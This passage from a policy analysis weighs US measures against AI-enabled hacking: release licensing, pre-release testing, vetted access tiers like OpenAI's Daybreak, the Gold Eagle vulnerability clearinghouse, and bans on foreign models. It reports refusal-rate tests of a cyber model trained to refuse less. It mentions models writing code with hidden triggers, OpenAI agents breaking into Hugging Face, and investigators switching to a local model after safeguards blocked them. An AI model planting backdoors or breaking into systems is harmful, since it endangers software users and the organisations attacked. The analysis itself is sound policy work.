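That protection is weaker if officials can respond to a refusal with an is-informed letter. A company might win in court, but only after weeks or months without its best product. "Licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June and July. However, that description rests on two cases, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. Whether it also fits the later framework depends on a text that the public can't read.

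Many critics object to how the government used its power more than to the power itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure and court review. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism.

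Members of Congress introduced two bills along these lines on July 23. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm. The Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent, catastrophic risk. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the government would have struggled to justify the June order under either standard with that report alone.

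Testing before release addresses the fear of attackers and spares customers the sudden loss of a tool. But GAO, Congress's audit office, found in November no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. Testers also have limited time. According to one source, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, yet Amazon raised the alarm two days after the launch.

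Developers outside the United States have little reason to take part. The order's testing also does not address weak code, because the classified tests measure a model's hacking abilities. A model could fall well below the threshold for those abilities and still write code without length checks or contain a hidden trigger.

Early testing could help an agency worried about its secret access, because it might give the NSA a head start in finding new flaws. Any specific limits on such use would be in the unpublished framework or in private agreements.

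### Access for approved users

Companies can also reserve a less restricted model for users they have checked, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. The government has influenced the list of Mythos partners since June.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a program called Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the outside filters that screen requests about hacking. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained further on security work and trained to refuse less.

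OpenAI measured how often each version answers advanced security requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. With its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous cyber model. In one example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided a tool when a user asked for one to bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies.

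The gap is mostly a difference in how often the models refuse. When OpenAI removed the outside filters but kept the general-purpose model, the completion rate rose only to 2.0%, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. The two models were much closer on tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better in one test at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse at finding flaws and writing good reports about them. GPT-5.6 Sol did best in a harder exploit test under the standard step limit.

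The 1.5% figure is also a poor guide to routine defensive work, because OpenAI chose unusually risky requests. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, including those who review code, investigate attacks or check patches.

Vetting solves part of the problem with "fix this code", because the company knows who is asking. OpenAI checks applicants' identity, makes them sign legal statements and monitors what they do. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much harder to use. Unlike Anthropic's program for Mythos, which admits organizations, Daybreak also accepts individuals. This partly answers Moussouris's complaint that most defenders will never qualify for the best tools.

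An approved user can still be dishonest. Peter Williams, who sold an American contractor's exploit components to a Russian broker, would probably have passed most identity checks. Companies need to monitor users to catch such people, though a patient insider can make harmful requests look like normal work.

Before an emergency, defenders also need approval to use AI models for security work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's investigators asked leading commercial models to help analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Aspen Digital reports that the investigators turned instead to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

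Someone has to choose the approved users, and early access is valuable for reasons other than security. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly approves the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee as a trusted partner. There is no evidence that this has happened. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such favoritism harder.

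Vetted access makes the second fear worse for spy agencies, because many approved users maintain software that the agencies' targets also run. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber has found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, all of which could give a user extra privileges. The company is working with partners to fix them.

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

The June 2 order also created a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. The government launched it in July as Gold Eagle, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) manage it together. Suppose three banks scan the same open-source library with AI models and all find the same missing length check. Without coordination, the library's maintainer gets three reports and has to work out that they describe one flaw. Gold Eagle is supposed to merge the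 reports, confirm that the flaw is real, and send the maintainer one report with a priority. It can also ask participants to divide up the code they scan.

The participants who found the flaw, the people at the clearinghouse who check the report, and the software's maker all know about the flaw before there is a patch. The clearinghouse contacts the maker through VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. The public documents do not establish who else can read the report.

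It is unclear whether intelligence agencies can read the clearinghouse's reports. The NSA had a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse and is part of the Department of War, one of its three managers. But the White House's launch announcement (2026) does not mention the NSA, and helping to design the system does not imply permission to read every report. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted two weeks after the launch that the administration had issued no guidance on confidentiality or data sharing.

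Companies that report flaws may also rely on a 2015 law that protects them when they share information about cyber threats. Under that law, Homeland Security can pass the information to agencies including the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Nobody has explained publicly whether Gold Eagle's reports reach them through this route. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* warned in early September that the law was due to expire at the end of the month, and advised companies to check what their contracts with the clearinghouse would protect.

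The uncertainty matters because participation is voluntary. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the program's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Anthropic promised in June to take part. The government could build trust among other companies by publishing which agencies have access and forbidding them to use reported flaws for spying.

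Moussouris raises a different objection in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, arguing that finding flaws "was never the bottleneck". She compares a reporting system without the means to handle the reports to an organism without a digestive system. She agrees that merging and checking reports could help overwhelmed maintainers. But people still have to design the fix, and a central office can't know the right order of repairs for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency at once.

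She also doubts that Gold Eagle can prevent much duplicate scanning, because it can coordinate only its participants, and other researchers will keep scanning whatever they choose. Private groups had already started three similar efforts in the month before the launch.

Moussouris's most serious warning is that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. If 1,000 organizations each hold five such flaws, an attacker who breaks into one learns about five. If they all send them to the same database, a single break-in could reveal 5,000. The risk is plausible, since by her account CISA itself left keys to its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. The danger falls if the clearinghouse deletes technical details quickly and software makers patch quickly, but nobody has solved the problem of slow patching.

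Aspen Digital cites figures that support the view that repair is the bottleneck. The median time to fully fix a flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws has risen from 32 to 43 days. Aspen Digital wants the government to give utilities and other vital services both AI tools and training, because a model that produces thousands of possible flaws is of little use to people who can't judge them. The June order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools.

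Moussouris goes further, suggesting laws that make commercial software makers liable for flaws and public funding for the open-source maintainers who repair them. She also recommends measuring how long repairs take before and after a program starts. Without a baseline, the government won't know whether Gold Eagle has helped.

If Gold Eagle does help, each installed patch will reduce the danger from attackers but also shut out any agency that was using the flaw, which is the second fear. Gold Eagle also has some value against planted weaknesses, but only those that someone finds and reports.

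### Limits on buying foreign models

A government can also refuse to use models it distrusts. In October 2026 the US government banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, as Moussouris mentions on her website. Such a ban doesn't require proof of a backdoor, because a customer can turn down a product on suspicion alone. This helps when testing can't rule out a hidden trigger.

It addresses only the third fear. What an agency in Washington installs does not affect a criminal who downloads DeepSeek to search for flaws or a foreign company that uses it to make repairs.

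Even against weak code, the protection is limited. A contractor might use a renamed version of a banned model without knowing where it came from, as the House committee chairmen warned in their November report. Buyers would still have to check the code that American models write. GAO lists two options for policymakers that would apply to models from any country: buying AI products according to their risk, and checking the output of AI security tools before and during use.

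A broader ban has greater drawbacks. Aspen Digital cites reports that the administration was considering a general ban on Chinese open-source models in July. If such a ban had been in force when Hugging Face was attacked, the investigators could not have used the model they fell back on. A ban limited to government computers avoids that problem but leaves private companies to decide for themselves whether to use the models.

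In the table below, a measure helps with the second fear if it lets agencies keep or replace their secret access.

| Measure | Attackers exploit flaws | Agencies lose secret access | Models write weak code or backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Helps until similar models are available elsewhere | Helps slightly by slowing some repairs | No help |
| Testing before release | Helps if the tests are good and developers take part | May give the NSA time to find new flaws | No help as now designed |
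| Access for approved users | Helps, except against dishonest or hacked users | Makes it worse | Little help |
| Gold Eagle | Helps if owners install the patches | Makes it worse, unless agencies can use the reports first | Helps with flaws that someone finds |
| Limits on buying foreign models | No help | No help | Helps with the banned models only |
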